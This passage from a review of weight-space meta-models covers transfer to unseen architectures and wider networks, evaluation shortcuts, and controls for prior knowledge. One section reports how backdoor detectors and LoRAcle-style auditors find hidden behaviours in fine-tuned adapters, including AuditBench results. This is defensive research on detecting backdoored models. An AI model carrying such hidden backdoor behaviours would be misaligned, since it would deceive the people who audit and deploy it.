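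Simply ranking the ResNets by their accuracy on the training images gave a tau of 0.64 to 0.83, higher than the 0.28 to 0.59 that Unterthiner and colleagues reached on the same networks.

Two studies from 2026 each compared several meta-models on a common set of unseen designs. Kozyra and Bronstein compared their own meta-model, UWE, with three graph meta-models and one made of equivariant layers for transformers. The equivariant model had 1.18 billion parameters but reached a tau of only 0.342, less than half of UWE's. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* also included per-layer statistics in its comparison. On vision transformers of unseen designs, predictions from these statistics ranked the networks fairly well but had an R² of 0.554 for the accuracies themselves, compared with 0.962 for the best hierarchical version.

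The plain graph came last in the second comparison, but this is weak evidence that graphs transfer badly. It had already done worse than the statistics on transformers of a single fixed design, where memory limits allowed only one step of message passing.

In both studies, the unseen designs were still vision transformers, like those used for training. Kozyra and Bronstein say that transfer between architecture families remains untested for UWE. CrossGMN, from Dayan and colleagues, accepted classifiers of new designs, but it doesn't predict properties.

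Comparisons that cover every kind of meta-model are hard to arrange. *The Reference Matters* leaves graph and equivariant designs out of its tests on large weight matrices because they need too much computation, and because an earlier study found that their training diverged when they read a single layer. It leaves out ProbeGen because that method needs the whole network. Researchers in the field have noticed the problem: *Adapters as Data* (2026) cites a paper by Ettling, Falk and colleagues titled *Weight space learning needs to unify benchmarking!*

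### Larger networks

A meta-model that can process a larger network may still predict its properties badly. UWE can complete a training step on GPT-2 Medium, for example, but the largest networks Kozyra and Bronstein tested its predictions on were about 40 times smaller.

UWE ranked networks larger than any it was trained on nearly as well as networks within its training size range, but its squared error rose from 0.223 to 0.509. The increase is partly because the larger networks' losses were further from those in the training set. The error from always guessing the training average also rose, from 0.972 to 1.551.

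These results also answer a doubt that Atkinson raised in 2024. Researchers had applied medium-sized meta-models only to small networks, and he was unsure whether a meta-model could work on networks larger than itself. His own had a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it read. The smaller version of UWE has 73,000 parameters, yet it reached a tau of 0.716 on networks with 2.8 to 9.1 million.

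Ma and colleagues tested a much wider range of sizes. They trained graph meta-models on MNIST INRs with 24 neurons in each hidden layer and tested them on INRs with up to 1,024, about 43 times as many. They also trained meta-models on CNNs with 16 channels per layer and tested them on CNNs with up to 512. They trained every network from its own random initial weights, so the wide networks were not enlarged copies of narrow ones.

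Their switch from sums to averages deals with duplicated neurons whose copies share the outgoing weights equally. But copies can also share a weight unequally. If a neuron with an outgoing weight of 6 becomes two identical neurons, their outgoing weights could be 3 and 3, or 5 and 1. The target computes the same function either way. A learned message function M will generally give different totals:

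M(3) + M(3) ≠ M(5) + M(1).

If each message is the weight times the sender's state h, both totals are 6h. Ma and colleagues therefore built a version whose messages use weights only in such products. This limits what the meta-model can express, but in their experiments it did not lower scores at the original width, and it gave the best transfer to wider networks.

Transfer also depended on how the target networks were trained. Half of the wide networks used the default starting weights of the PyTorch software library. The other half used maximal-update parameterisation (µP), which adjusts the starting weights and learning rates to the width so that narrow and wide networks learn in similar ways. All the meta-models transferred much better to the µP networks. Scores stayed nearly constant across all widths only for the version with product messages on µP networks.

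Here too, a model could rank networks well but predict their accuracies badly. For the widest µP networks trained on CIFAR-10, an unmodified ScaleGMN had a tau of 0.761 but an R² of −1.450, much worse than guessing the mean accuracy for every network. Shifting and rescaling its predictions would have raised R² to 0.682. With averaging and the related changes, tau was almost the same, at 0.756, but R² was 0.714 without any correction. Either version could therefore have helped someone choose the best of several networks, but only the second gave usable accuracy estimates without correction.

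Ma and colleagues did not vary depth. Their theoretical guarantees also assume that the wide networks were trained with the same optimiser and data as the narrow ones, with settings adjusted by µP. The guarantees may therefore not apply to networks downloaded from a public hub, since the person downloading a network can't choose how its owner trained it.

### Properties and behaviours absent from training

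A classifier with a fixed list of answers can't name a property outside that list, but with methods that match weights to text, users can add new names after training. One such method, ProbeX, picked the right object from 30 names that weren't used in training for 89.8% of Stable Diffusion adapters. Language models that answer questions about weights are more flexible because they don't need a list.

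The problem is milder for backdoor detectors because the answer is always yes or no, but the attack may be new. Z-PEFT's AUROC on unfamiliar kinds of adapter ranged from 0.263 to 0.998. The weight oracle from Kabra and colleagues had to generalize further because it was trained only on harmless faults, although one of those faults closely resembled a backdoor.

How closely a new behaviour resembles the training examples probably matters a lot, but researchers rarely measure it. *LoRAcles* reports generalisation far beyond the training data, but success varies between collections of hidden behaviours. The LoRAcle in *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras*, trained on 2,500 adapters, gave at least one right answer for 45% of 20 held-out fine-tuned models but for only 14.3% of the AuditBench models. A single success rate on "unseen behaviours" is therefore a poor guide to how well the method would do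 on another collection.

### Why a high score can mislead

A meta-model can score well by recognising training settings that correlate with the property. The control is to predict the property from the settings alone, then measure how much the weights improve the prediction. In the Small CNN Zoo, the settings alone predicted accuracy with an R² of 0.92 to 0.94. Ma and colleagues adapted this control to larger networks by training networks with the same 200 combinations of settings at every width, then ranking the wide networks by the accuracy of the narrow networks with the same settings.

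Kozyra and Bronstein's main comparison lacks this control. They ranked networks only within each design, so information about which designs do well could not help. But they trained every design with the same 12 combinations of learning rate and amount of data. A meta-model could therefore rank a design's 12 networks by identifying each one's combination and using how well that combination usually works. Ranking the networks by each combination's average result on the training designs would show how well this shortcut works.

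Scores also rise when the training set contains close relatives of the test networks, such as checkpoints from the same training run or adapters trained on the same dataset. The classifier in Rane's pilot study, for example, scored 100% because it identified datasets it had been trained on. When Rane held out whole datasets, weight statistics were no longer clearly better than guessing. Researchers can avoid inflated scores by splitting a collection by run, dataset or family, depending on what the meta-model should generalise to.

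Another problem is that general-purpose language models already know a lot about famous networks and datasets. When Ahmed reordered a CIFAR-10 classifier's outputs, Claude still named them in the dataset's usual order. This control works because the weights and prior knowledge then lead to different answers. Shuffling the weights instead tests whether a model could have guessed the answer from the rest of the prompt. In WeightBench, Marasini and colleagues also guard against prior knowledge by using reordered and rotated targets.
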